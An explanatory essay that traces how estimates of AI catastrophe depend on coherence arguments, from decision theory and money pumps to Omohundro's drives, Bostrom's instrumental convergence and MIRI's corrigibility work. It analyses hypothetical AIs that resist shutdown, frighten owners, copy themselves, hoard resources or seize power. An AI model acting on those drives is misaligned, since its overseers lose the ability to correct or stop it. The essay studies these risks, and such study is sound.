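# How much published AI catastrophe estimates depend on coherence arguments

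## What coherence arguments say, and what it means for an estimate to depend on them

Some researchers who study AI risk have published estimates of the probability that advanced AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity. Part of the case for taking that danger seriously has been the idea that advanced AI will be an expected-utility maximizer, an agent that can be described as choosing the option with the highest probability-weighted value under one fixed utility function. The arguments for this idea are called coherence arguments. In outline, the reasoning is that an agent that does not fit this description will make choices that are worse by its own standards, and that a sufficiently advanced AI will not make such choices. Stephen Omohundro introduced this reasoning to discussions of AI in papers from 2007 and 2008, and critics have disputed it since 2018. Apart from whether the reasoning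 is sound, working out how much the published probabilities depend on it takes a little decision theory.

### Expected utility and the four axioms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) introduces utility with a choice of holidays. A traveller likes Cardiff better than Bangkok and Bangkok better than Amsterdam. To find out how much better, offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. Suppose that happens when Cardiff has a 3/4 chance. If Amsterdam counts as 0 and Cardiff as 1, Bangkok must count as 3/4, because 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. In general, the expected utility of a lottery is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability:

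EU(L) = Σ u(outcome) × p(outcome)

The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as with a temperature scale. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would be 4.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries can be represented as maximizing the expected value of some utility function if and only if those preferences satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. This result is called the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) theorem.

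Completeness requires an agent, for any two options, to prefer one or be indifferent between them. This is easy when comparing two investment portfolios, but harder when choosing between making two more people literate and letting two more people live to sixty. Someone might have no settled view on that choice, which is different from judging the options exactly equal.

Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. A car buyer breaks this axiom by ranking B at least as high as A because of its speed, and C at least as high as B because of its safety, but preferring A to C because A is prettier.

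Continuity requires that, given a bad, a middling and a good option, some gamble between the bad and the good is exactly as attractive as the middling one, however bad the bad one is. For example, most people will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill and so accept a minute chance that a car kills them, even though they insist that they would never gamble their life for $10.

Independence is the axiom that people most famously violate. If an agent likes B at least as much as A, mixing each of them with the same chance of some third outcome should not change the ranking. The French economist Maurice Allais devised a test of this in the 1950s, and the encyclopedia gives a version with a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, a person can have $2,400 whatever ticket comes up, or $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people take the sure $2,400. The second choice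 removes the $2,400 from those 66 tickets in both options, which leaves $2,400 on 34 tickets or $2,500 on 33, and many of the same people switch to the $2,500. No utility function fits both answers, because with u($0) set at 0, the first answer means that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second means the reverse.

The theorem establishes that two descriptions of an agent are equivalent. It does not involve losses or imply anything about which agents will exist. A reason to expect an agent to satisfy the axioms must come from elsewhere, usually from the money pump argument.

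### A money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It holds A and ten dollars, and it will pay a dollar to swap what it has for something it prefers. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a dollar. The agent accepts, and now holds C and nine dollars. It then pays a dollar to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. It ends up with A and seven dollars, three dollars less than it started with, although it preferred what it got in each trade. The trader can then repeat the cycle.

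In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes an academic in 1955 whose dean has three contracts to offer. The better-paid jobs are less prestigious, and the academic's preferences among the three form a cycle. He pays the dean three $20 bribes to switch contracts and ends up with the one he started with. The example comes from a 1955 paper, and the name "money pump" dates from 1965.

An agent that knows all three offers are coming can escape the money pump by turning one down. Gustafsson grants that foresight defeats the standard version, but he constructs others that, he argues, also work on an agent who looks ahead. He believes that compelling money pumps exist for completeness, transitivity and independence, though for continuity he finds only something close to one. His pumps for transitivity and independence assume completeness, which is partly why critics since 2023 have targeted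 that axiom. He concludes that an agent whose preferences violate these axioms is being irrational. Agents can be irrational, so a forecast about AI also needs a reason to expect that AI systems won't have such preferences.

### The coherence argument

The version that matters for AI supplies it with a premise about what advanced systems will be like:

1. An agent that cannot be represented as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
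2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI will be representable as an expected-utility maximizer.

A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Paying three dollars to get A back is a dominated strategy because the agent could have kept A for free. Proponents usually support the opening premise by citing a "coherence theorem", often the VNM theorem. Whether any theorem establishes that premise is disputed, and the reason is clear from the statement of the VNM theorem above.

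The premise about advanced AI is an empirical prediction, because being vulnerable to loss does not by itself make an agent consistent. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), published by the research group AI Impacts, lists four conditions for the prospect of loss to change an agent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency among its preferences, the realistic chance of loss must be large enough to be worth attention, the agent must respond to that chance by wanting to become consistent, and it must be able to alter its own preferences. Katja Grace, who wrote that page, describes two other routes to consistency in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021): designers and selection procedures may favour consistent systems, and consistent systems may outcompete inconsistent ones.

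Grace concludes that the pressure towards coherence is real but of unknown strength. Humans still give Allais's answers after hundreds of thousands of years under whatever pressure exists, which suggests that the pressure can be weak. She is careful not to rely too heavily on this, because computers have quickly done things that took biological and cultural evolution that long.

### The rest of the way to catastrophe

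An expected-utility maximizer need not be dangerous. The argument places no restriction on what the utility function rewards, and in principle it could reward sitting still. Two philosophers, Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examine the reasoning that is supposed to lead from there to disaster. With their distinctions in place, the chain continues roughly like this:

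4. The AI will have goals concerning the wider world.
5. Power would help it to achieve almost any such goal.
6. It will therefore pursue power.
7. It will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if it succeeded.
8. Its developers will fail to train this tendency out, or to notice it, before they deploy the system.
9. The AI will be capable enough to succeed, and the result will be a catastrophe.

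Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources, survival and power. Thorstad objects that writers infer that agents will pursue power from the fact that power is useful to them. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent could also want some power without wanting nearly enough to push humanity aside.

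Expected-utility maximization enters the argument at this step. As Thorstad notes, arguments that agents will pursue what is useful to them often assume that AI systems have goals and optimize for them in something like the expected-utility sense. A sound coherence argument would justify that assumption. It would not rebut his bank example, however, since a perfect maximizer can have a utility function that penalizes harming people very heavily. Rebutting the example requires the separate claim that developers will fail to give AI such values.

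Tarsney assumes that agents maximize expected utility without relying on a coherence argument. He proves results about power for such agents and calls the assumption "undeniably" substantive. In a footnote he mentions a possible defence, that optimization will weed out agents prone to sure losses, but he is sceptical of it. He keeps the assumption because it is the field's standard account of instrumental rationality.

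### What a published estimate consists of

An estimate of catastrophe needs to specify an event, a date and any conditions it assumes. The event could be human extinction, or the permanent loss of human control with people still alive. The date matters because a risk by 2070 must be at least as large as the same risk by 2040. As an example of conditions, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* assumes that humanity will build superhuman AI and that nobody will take further special action to reduce the danger. Someone who put a probability on its conclusion would be giving the risk under those assumptions, which could be far higher than their overall estimate.

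Finally, only some estimates come with a derivation. One example is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument, which, as Thorstad sets it out, has six premises with a date of 2070: building powerful, agentic AI will become possible and affordable; there will be strong incentives to build it; aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; some of the misaligned ones will seek power over humans in high-impact ways; the problem will grow until humanity is fully disempowered; and that will be an existential catastrophe. In Carlsmith's own version, each premise is conditional on those before it, so a reader can assign each a probability and multiply them to get an estimate. A reader who rejects one of the supporting arguments can lower the probability of the premise it supports and recompute, which isn't possible with a bare percentage from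 an interview.

### Three grades of dependence

Estimates fall into three grades according to the role the coherence argument plays in them. The argument is an *explicit premise* if the estimate's published derivation uses it. It is *background support* if the derivation does not use it, or there is no derivation, but the author uses the argument elsewhere to defend an assumption behind the estimate, such as the claim that advanced AI will pursue goals relentlessly. Otherwise, it has *no stated role*.

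These grades describe what an author has put on record, not how much the estimate depends on coherence arguments. An explicit premise may be one of several supports for a single step and contribute little. An estimate published without a derivation can never reach the top grade, even if its author privately relied heavily on coherence arguments. An author may also have been influenced by these arguments years ago and never mentioned them, so "no stated role" does not prove that the estimate is independent of them.

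### Withdrawing the argument and refuting its conclusion

If the coherence argument has a fatal flaw, we lose one reason to believe that advanced AI will maximize expected utility. That doesn't show that it won't, since there may be other reasons to believe it will.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) lists three reasons to expect superhuman AI to be goal-directed, that is, to choose actions because they bring about particular outcomes. Goal-directed systems are economically valuable, machine-learning training may produce them even when nobody intends it, and coherence arguments may imply that somewhat goal-directed systems become more so over time. The first two reasons do not depend on coherence arguments.

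Losing the coherence argument is different from discovering that its conclusion is false, which would take evidence that advanced AI will not behave as a maximizer, whatever the reasons for expecting that it would. Suppose an author thinks it 60% likely that advanced AI will maximize expected utility, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% if it does and 10% if it does not. The overall estimate is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 22%. Suppose also that losing the coherence argument would lower the author's 60% to 50%, because the other reasons for expecting maximization remain.

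| Situation | Chance that advanced AI maximizes expected utility | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The author accepts the argument | 60% | 22% |
| The author withdraws the argument | 50% | 20% |
| The author learns that the conclusion is false | 0% | 10% |

Withdrawing the coherence arguments changes the estimate by two points, and refuting them changes it by twelve. Both changes depend on the gap between the 30% and the 10%. An author who thinks goal-directed systems are equally dangerous whether or not they maximize anything would use a single figure in place of the 30% and the 10%, so the estimate would be the same in all three rows.

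How wide the gap should be is contested. Grace thinks utility maximization is what makes a large class of goals deadly, because a maximizer has a reason to control anything that bears on its goal. A system could instead push towards an outcome in many situations without seizing every opportunity to bring it about. She imagines a household robot built from a huge number of reflexes, which reliably tidies the house but has no impulse to find strange new ways of doing so or to make itself more consistent. Such machines might satisfy economic demand. If so, the reasons that remain once coherence arguments are set aside would support a milder kind of goal-directedness than the danger requires. But she also notes that exact maximization is computationally intractable, so every physical agent falls short of it, including humans, who already seem to her close enough to maximizers to be alarming.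 If they are, learning that AI will not be a perfect maximizer should do little to lower an estimate. The estimate should fall if AI will stay well short of even the human degree of consistency, but a gap in a proof about preferences cannot establish that.

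## 2007–2014: Omohundro derives AI drives from expected utility theory, and Bostrom keeps the drives without the derivation

Stephen Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, was one of at least five groups he knew of that were trying to write programs able to inspect and rewrite their own code. Someone who understands the current version of such a program may not understand what it turns itself into. Omohundro thought he could use economics to predict what the later versions would be like. He made the case in a paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, and in a talk on it in San Francisco in September 2007, which he published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). A second paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), came out in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in February 2008.

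Both papers argue that self-improvement pushes AI systems of every design towards the same architecture, an expected-utility maximizer that represents its beliefs as probabilities and keeps them separate from its utility function.

### From vulnerabilities to a utility function

Von Neumann and Morgenstern based expected utility theory on axioms. Omohundro saw that this was not enough for a forecast, because nobody can count on an AI with a long and messy history to obey them. He thought it would be a stronger argument to show that a system loses something by breaking the axioms. So he recast them in terms of "vulnerabilities", situations in which an agent uses up resources and gets nothing it values in return. He meant the physical resources of space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work).

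The simplest vulnerability is the circular preference behind the money pump. It can do harm even without a trader, because someone whose preferences among three cities form a cycle will keep driving from one to the next, wasting time and fuel. Other vulnerabilities involve chance. Suppose a bettor believes that each of the two horses in a race has a 60% chance of winning. For either horse, she will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if that horse wins. A bookmaker who sells her both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out a dollar whichever horse wins. Omohundro calls such combinations "Dutch bets", though the usual name is Dutch books.

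He then states a theorem that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as an expected-utility maximizer. The mathematics is in the appendix to the 2007 paper. The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that any such theorem exists, and complains that the error went uncorrected for more than a decade.

Even a sound theorem would not explain why an AI would remove its vulnerabilities. Omohundro offered an explanation that October in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007). He argued that an AI acts to achieve its goals, and that improving its own program would make every later action more effective, so it will rewrite itself if it can. A system that can model itself and is trying to improve will look for its vulnerabilities and remove them, because each is by definition a loss by its own standards. Once none are left, the theorem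 applies and the system behaves as an expected-utility maximizer.

Omohundro argues that people have not gone through this process because they cannot edit themselves at will, and evolution repairs only the weaknesses that something is currently exploiting. In the San Francisco talk, he describes a male bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. If the species had evolved among such cars, males that ignored bumpers would have left more offspring. A self-improving AI could search through situations it had never met and fix such a flaw before anything exploited it.

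The theorem supplies the opening premise of the coherence argument, and self-modification is Omohundro's reason for the premise that advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies. Software that rewrites itself plainly meets one of the conditions that AI Impacts later listed, the ability to alter its own preferences. The likely losses may still be too small to be worth attention, and Omohundro allowed for this. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his March 2008 presentation of the second paper, he says that an AI will have an incentive to eliminate its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". An AI might therefore move toward full rationality but stop well short of it.

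### The chess robot, one drive at a time

Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose utility is the number of chess games it wins. He told the AGI conference that, unless its designers are very careful, the robot will try to stop people unplugging it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He attributes this behaviour to drives, which are tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

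Of the main drives, only the drive to represent goals as a single utility function needs the theorem. The robot will have the others if it has a goal about the future and can foresee some of the consequences of its actions, though how far it takes them can still depend on whether it maximizes utility.

Omohundro's argument for self-improvement assumes only that a system has a goal. A robot that learns to search chess positions twice as fast will win more games for the rest of its existence, and a robot with muddled preferences could see that as easily as a maximizer could. The argument would be circular if it assumed maximization, because self-improvement is supposed to turn the robot into a maximizer.

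Suppose the owners also want the robot to play checkers. It then needs a way to decide which game to play, and a utility function provides one by assigning a number to each outcome. Omohundro gives two reasons to expect the robot to end up with such a function. The first is the theorem, which implies that a robot without vulnerabilities chooses *as if* it were maximizing some utility function, though that function need not be written down anywhere inside it. The second is that later versions of the robot will keep rewriting its code, and a rewrite may lose goals that are only implicit in a complicated algorithm, so the robot has a reason to make its goals explicit.

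But the robot can have clear goals without having a single utility function. It could record "more chess" and "more checkers" as separate aims, with no rate of exchange between them, and guard that record carefully. To rule this out, Omohundro has to go back to the theorem and to the claim that a robot with no rate of exchange would waste resources.

Goal preservation requires much less of an agent. In Omohundro's *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the chess robot has a reason to resist when someone tries to change its utility function so that it also plays checkers, because hours spent on checkers are hours not spent on chess. The robot only has to foresee that its later self will act on whatever goals it has by then. Omohundro acknowledges three exceptions. A utility function might refer to its own stored value, so that changing the function is the best way to satisfy it. It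 might be so large that the agent gains by deleting parts it never expects to use. And an agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and reveal this to deter rivals, a case Omohundro credits to the researcher Carl Shulman.

*The Basic AI Drives* extends the point to the part of the system that measures utility. A chess robot told to make the number in its win counter as large as possible can increment the counter without playing chess. A false count is of no use to a robot whose goal is to win actual games. Both robots may be perfect maximizers, but they behave differently because they have different goals.

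Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) argues for self-protection by saying that if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play any once someone turns you off, you should try to stay on. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew understands this and explains it to friends. A post from a Utrecht University research group, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside its search space. That seems right about ordinary chess engines, and it means that maximization isn't enough to produce the drive. An engine can consistently pick the highest-scoring move without any representation of an off switch. Omohundro's robot is dangerous because it plans in the physical world, which includes its off switch.

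Maximization might still strengthen the drive to avoid shutdown. At Stanford, Omohundro said that a utility maximizer will do anything it can to prevent shutdown, since shutdown is about the worst thing that can happen to it. That follows if its utility function assigns value only to chess. A maximizer that gave enough weight to its owners' wishes would let them turn it off, so the strength of the drive depends mostly on what the utility function values.

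Omohundro called the acquisition of resources "the source of most of the scary scenarios". A robot built to win games could win more of them with more computers and energy, and since most matter and energy lies beyond the Earth, "the damn thing wants to build a spaceship". A goal and some foresight are enough to make a robot want more resources than it has, but how much more depends on the goal. A robot that wants to win as many games as possible never has enough, while one that wants to win a hundred might stop. Omohundro considered giving AI systems goals with built-in limits on resource use, but he expected the pressure to acquire more to remain. Some goals reverse the drive, and LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible.

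The efficient use of resources is a partial exception to the rule that a goal and foresight suffice. Any robot with a goal has a reason to avoid waste, but Omohundro derives something more exact, which he calls the resource balance principle. Suppose the chess robot divides a fixed amount of memory S between a program for openings, which gets s₁, and a program for endgames, which gets s₂. At the best division, a little more memory would add the same expected utility in either place:

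∂EU/∂s₁ = ∂EU/∂s₂, where s₁ + s₂ = S

The robot should move some memory to the endgame program if that program would gain more from it. Omohundro applies the same rule to the sizes of hearts and lungs, and to which memories are worth keeping. This result, among the least alarming of his, does need the theorem, because the equation has no meaning for an agent without a utility function.

### Early doubts about the strength of the drives

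Carl Shulman wrote about the danger itself in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010), a report for MIRI, which was then called the Singularity Institute. He considers an AI that could plausibly overpower humanity but could not be confident of doing so. Such an AI has to compare cooperation with an attack that may fail. If p is the chance that the attack succeeds, it has reason to attack only when

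p × u(success) + (1 − p) × u(failure) > u(cooperation)

If success is worth 100 to the AI and failure 0, an AI that values cooperation at 60 needs a better than 60% chance of winning for aggression to be worthwhile, and one that values cooperation at 95 needs better than 95%. A weaker AI is less likely to win, so it also has less reason to try. Shulman suggests that if robustly safe AI proves infeasible, developers could reduce the risk by building systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and by credibly committing to narrow the gap between what an AI would gain from cooperation and from successful aggression.

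In this analysis, expected-utility reasoning can deter an AI from conflict. A maximizer that gains enough from cooperation will not risk a war, whereas an agent that tried to seize power regardless of the odds might. So even an author who accepts the coherence argument cannot assume that it raises the probability of catastrophe, because the effect depends on what the AI wants and on its chances of getting it by force.

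Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the derivation as part of a study of famous AI predictions. Their *AI prediction case study 5* (2013) separates a weak thesis, that AI of a generic design could come to have these drives, from a strong one, that it very likely would. They call the weak thesis "nearly certainly true", because each step towards the drives makes the AI better at achieving its original goal. The strong thesis needs more support because, as they describe it, the expected utility theorem shows that an agent that is not a maximizer will be exploitable, which does not by itself drive the agent to become one.

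Exact maximization is computationally intractable, so a real system can get only part of the benefit of being rational, as Omohundro acknowledged. Becoming a maximizer is also risky from the agent's own point of view. Maximizers are "totalitarian", in that they sacrifice anything missing from their utility function for the smallest gain in what it contains. An agent with a limited understanding of itself might leave out something it cares about and never get it back, so it could reasonably decide not to take the risk.

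The most damaging of these points concerns the size of the losses. People buy extended warranties and fall for marketing tricks, but they don't generally hand over their money repeatedly to the same trader. An AI that was equally good at limiting its losses would be under only weak pressure to become fully rational. A system that is not yet a maximizer has no reason to find small avoidable losses intolerable, as a maximizer would.

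Omohundro's inference that a system will remove a vulnerability once it finds one follows easily only if the system already minds every loss. His proviso about expense supports the more modest conclusion that a self-improving AI would remove the vulnerabilities that cause it large losses, or that it expects to encounter, and might leave the rest. The pressure to remove them would be strongest where rivals are looking for weaknesses to exploit.

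Armstrong and colleagues also cite humans as counterexamples, since many people make no effort to become more rational and some accept being less rational in exchange for pleasure. A commenter on the post replied that rationality is only a means in Omohundro's argument, so someone who gives it up for an end is no more a counterexample than someone who spends their earnings on a trip to Tahiti. The reply is fair, but it implies that an agent can have good reasons to remain less than fully rational. In the case study, Armstrong and colleagues ultimately recommend Omohundro's account as a simplified model, comparable to supply and demand curves, that designers could use to explain how their own systems would differ from it.

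### Bostrom's version

By then the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had published his own account of the drives in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). He credits Omohundro with "two pioneering papers" and says that their underlying idea is the same, though his treatment differs in some substantial ways. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug. He notes that nobody would normally say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, even though doing so keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with many of their goals.

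Bostrom calls the idea the instrumental convergence thesis, and he discusses five means that would be useful across a wide range of final goals and situations: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals intact, improving one's cognition, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. He argues for each by explaining how it would help an agent achieve its goals. For example, an agent that still exists next year can work towards its goal then, and it is more likely to do so if it still has that goal.

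Bostrom's argument does not use the VNM theorem, and his paper's discussion mentions von Neumann only as the namesake of self-replicating space probes. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He says explicitly that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational in every domain.

When Bostrom does discuss the reasoning behind Omohundro's theorem, he rejects it. He describes a savvy bookmaker who profits from an agent's incoherent beliefs, but denies that this gives agents any "strong general instrumental reasons" to remove all the incoherence. An agent that does not expect to meet such a bookmaker, or that has a policy of not betting, loses little and saves itself some effort. Bostrom is discussing beliefs, not preferences, but his reply also applies to any money pump that depends on someone turning up to offer the trades.

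Bostrom uses expected utility in one of his footnotes, about an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, an expected-utility maximizer can use further resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less than the last, but as long as no alternative has higher expected utility, the agent keeps checking and acquiring resources to do so. An agent that only needed to be 99% sure would stop. For open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, more resources always help, so this argument isn't necessary. The claim that even modest goals lead to unlimited acquisition therefore depends much more on maximization than the rest of the thesis does. Bostrom assumes the agent in this example is a maximizer and doesn't argue that advanced AI will be one.

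Omohundro tried to explain how a system with conflicting goals would come to have one consistent set. Bostrom drops that explanation and starts with an agent that already has a final goal and pursues it competently, so readers who doubt that AI systems will be like that need a reason from elsewhere. Omohundro's derivation didn't provide a full reason either, because he also assumed goals when he defined an intelligent system as one that is trying to accomplish some goal by acting in the world. His theorem was meant to show that goal-directed systems would become consistent, and it didn't explain why AI would be goal-directed at all.

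Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the instrumental convergence thesis to a much larger audience, again without resting it on the VNM theorem. The book compares humanity's future position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. It adds that controlling a superintelligence looks quite difficult and that we may get only one chance. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) similarly cites Omohundro for the observation that more resources help with nearly all goals, which requires no theorem. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report also argues from the usefulness of power.

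### No probability to support

None of these works derives a probability of catastrophe from the drives, and neither Omohundro nor Bostrom offers a figure. At Stanford, Omohundro quoted the statistician Irving Good, who had predicted in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would leave human intelligence far behind. Omohundro said that if there was "any chance" Good was right, people needed to study the consequences very carefully. Shulman's analysis depends on the AI's chance of winning a conflict, which is different from the chance of a catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues give their conclusions in words rather than numbers, and consider it "plausible but unproven" that realistic utility-based agents would seek power in ways that endanger people. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom concludes only that we cannot "blithely assume" that a superintelligence with an innocuous-sounding goal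 would leave human interests alone.

The three grades of dependence therefore do not apply to anything in this period. Omohundro introduced the coherence argument to the field as a reason to design AI carefully, and Bostrom had dropped it before either of them estimated the danger numerically.

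## 2015–2022: Coherence in the writing of MIRI researchers, and the probabilities they gave

Omohundro predicted that a chess-playing robot would try to stop people unplugging it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in California, tried to describe an AI that wouldn't. They wanted it to have a property they called corrigibility, which means that it lets its operators shut it down or change its goals, even though this will stop it achieving its current goals. The researchers did not find a design that satisfied them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, came to believe that whatever makes an AI good at planning also makes it hard to correct, and his explanation relied partly on coherence. By 2022 he was warning that a powerful AI built with existing techniques would almost certainly kill everyone.

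### The shutdown problem

Two papers by MIRI researchers make the modelling choice to give agents utility functions and have them maximize expected utility. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares and others, is about AI that accepts correction, and *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares, is about instrumental convergence. A researcher needs an exact description of what an agent wants to prove anything about how it will behave, and a utility function provides one. Such a model can expose a problem without showing that real AI systems will have it.

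Shutdown is awkward for such an agent. Suppose a robot assigns a utility of 10 to delivering a cup of coffee, and 5 to being off because its owner pressed a button. It loses 5 if the owner presses the button, so it has a reason to block it. If the 5 is raised to 15, the robot gains from being off, so it has a reason to press the button itself or frighten its owner into pressing it. Setting both numbers to 10 removes both incentives, but an indifferent robot has no reason to use any resources to keep the button working.

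In the first of their online debates, held in September 2021 and later published, Yudkowsky told the AI researcher Richard Ngo about a workshop where a roomful of people had spent several days trying to design a system that would accept shutdown without steering people into shutting it down. He said they had proposed more and more complicated systems and found a flaw in every one.

He also rejected an approach he associated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which the AI is uncertain about what is valuable. Such an AI has a reason to accept correction, because a correction gives it information about what people want. It loses that reason once it has learned everything it expects to learn from people.

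Yudkowsky was dismissive of solutions from outside MIRI. In his example, a system learns only from situations it has been in, and its designers leave shutdowns out of its training, so it never learns to avoid them. He did not think this would work for an AI that can imagine situations it has never been in, because it could figure out what it would lose by being shut down.

One group's failure to find a design is weak evidence that none exists. Yudkowsky was aware that it is also evidence about a particular kind of agent, one built with a utility function. He told Ngo that people have to use an expected-utility framework to do these exercises at all, and that they then propose to escape the problem by building an AI that is good at achieving things but has no expected utilities in it. To answer them, he needed to show that a sufficiently competent AI would have much the same structure even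 if nobody wrote a utility function into it.

### From wasted fruit to expected utility

Yudkowsky had already argued for this in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. He asks why anyone should expect an advanced AI to reason with probabilities and utilities just because textbooks use them. He answers with a series of examples in which an agent that does not fit that description wastes something it wants.

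Robert runs a hospital and cares only about how many lives he saves. He can pay $1 million for a liver transplant that will save one life, or $100,000 for a dialysis machine that will save three. If he buys the transplant instead of the machine, he saves two fewer lives and spends $900,000 more. To avoid all such mistakes, he has to spend as if he had put a single price on a life, whether or not he has one in mind. If that price were $500,000, he would take the options that cost less per life and refuse those that cost more, though this rule needs adjusting when an option costs more than he has left.

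The next example involves more than one goal. Alice has eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and an orange, three apples fewer than she started with. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least four apples, and her second only if it is worth at most two.

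To bring in probability, Yudkowsky turns Allais's experiment into a money pump. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose someone with these preferences faces a coin toss and a switch set to A. Heads gives her nothing. Tails gives her the certain $1 million if the switch is at A, or the 90% chance of $5 million if it is at B. Before the toss, A gives her a 50% chance of $1 million and B gives her a 45% chance of $5 million, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, A would now give her $1 million for certain, so she pays another penny to move it back. She could have kept both pennies by leaving the switch at A. As with the simpler money pump, though, someone who foresaw the second offer could refuse the first.

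In a footnote, Yudkowsky calls his examples intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist. He refers readers to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the real argument, but admits he does not know how to turn it into a simple demonstration. As he states it, any rule for acting on observations either amounts to Bayesian updating from some starting beliefs or is strictly worse than a rule that does. Unlike the VNM theorem, this is a theorem about dominated strategies. But it assumes that each outcome already has a number for how bad it is, so it supports the use of probabilities more directly than the use of a utility function.

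Arbital's *Coherence theorems* says that the caveats often make the standard proofs much more complicated than simple examples suggest. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* quotes and rejects statements about such theorems, beginning with Yudkowsky's remark about the Allais case.

In the 2017 essay, Yudkowsky treats expected utility as a guarded prediction about real AI. He concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But if an AI is much more capable than people are, any remaining incoherence may be too subtle for them to notice, and it will look coherent to them. He therefore offers expected utility as an interim answer to how a sufficiently advanced AI would look to us, by default and at least approximately. This partly answers the objection that no physical system can maximize exactly. It still assumes that the AI will avoid the losses that people can see,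 and Yudkowsky does not explain what would make it do so.

### Why good planning would get in the way of correction

In the debates with Ngo, Yudkowsky gave the missing explanation of how an AI would become coherent. Omohundro had expected an AI to remove its inconsistencies by rewriting itself, but Yudkowsky expected training to remove them. For example, an AI might trade five apples for something on Monday, trade that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trade the oranges for four apples. It has lost an apple, and training that rewards results will discourage it from doing so again. Yudkowsky expected that after enough of these corrections, the parts of its thinking would work toward the same ends, although nothing inside it enforces consistency overall.

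Ngo asked how much of this depended on the AI explicitly reasoning about utility functions. Yudkowsky replied that such reasoning might come at a later stage, after the AI had simply learned to do difficult things. He gave the example of a cat, which will catch the mouse in many different surroundings. No particular part of its brain has to search for ways to catch mice, because evolution and the cat's own failures have adjusted many parts in ways that all help. Yudkowsky called this "consequentialism", meaning roughly what others call goal-directedness, not the ethical theory.

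Soares, who moderated the debates, wrote up his understanding of how this makes correction difficult. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A task as hard as saving the world needs a plan that will work in a wide range of circumstances.
2. Such a plan must include ways of getting round obstacles, and its parts must not undo each other's work.
3. Training an AI until it can produce such plans will tend to give it a general ability to stay on course.
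4. If people shut the AI down or change its goals, they knock the plan off course, as any other obstacle would.
5. A corrigible AI must therefore overcome obstacles in general but make an exception for this one.

Soares compared shutting down an AI to scattering a laser beam, and changing its goals to putting a mirror in the beam's path. In this analogy, the operators want a beam that can refocus itself in fog and find its way past mirrors, but that doesn't correct for their own interference. Yudkowsky called the analogy a good one. He said that corrigibility was "moderately strongly contrary to" the ability to make powerful plans, not merely separate from it.

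Much of this argument needs no theorem, because a goal and some foresight are enough to give an AI a reason to avoid shutdown, as they were for Omohundro's robot. The argument relies on coherence when it claims that all competent planning has the same structure, so that accepting correction would be an exception to a pattern that holds everywhere else. Yudkowsky identified that structure with expected utility because, he said, a dozen mathematical results point to it and people who have looked for alternatives have found nothing comparable. In the debates, then, expected utility is both a prediction about what training will produce and a reason to think alignment is hard.

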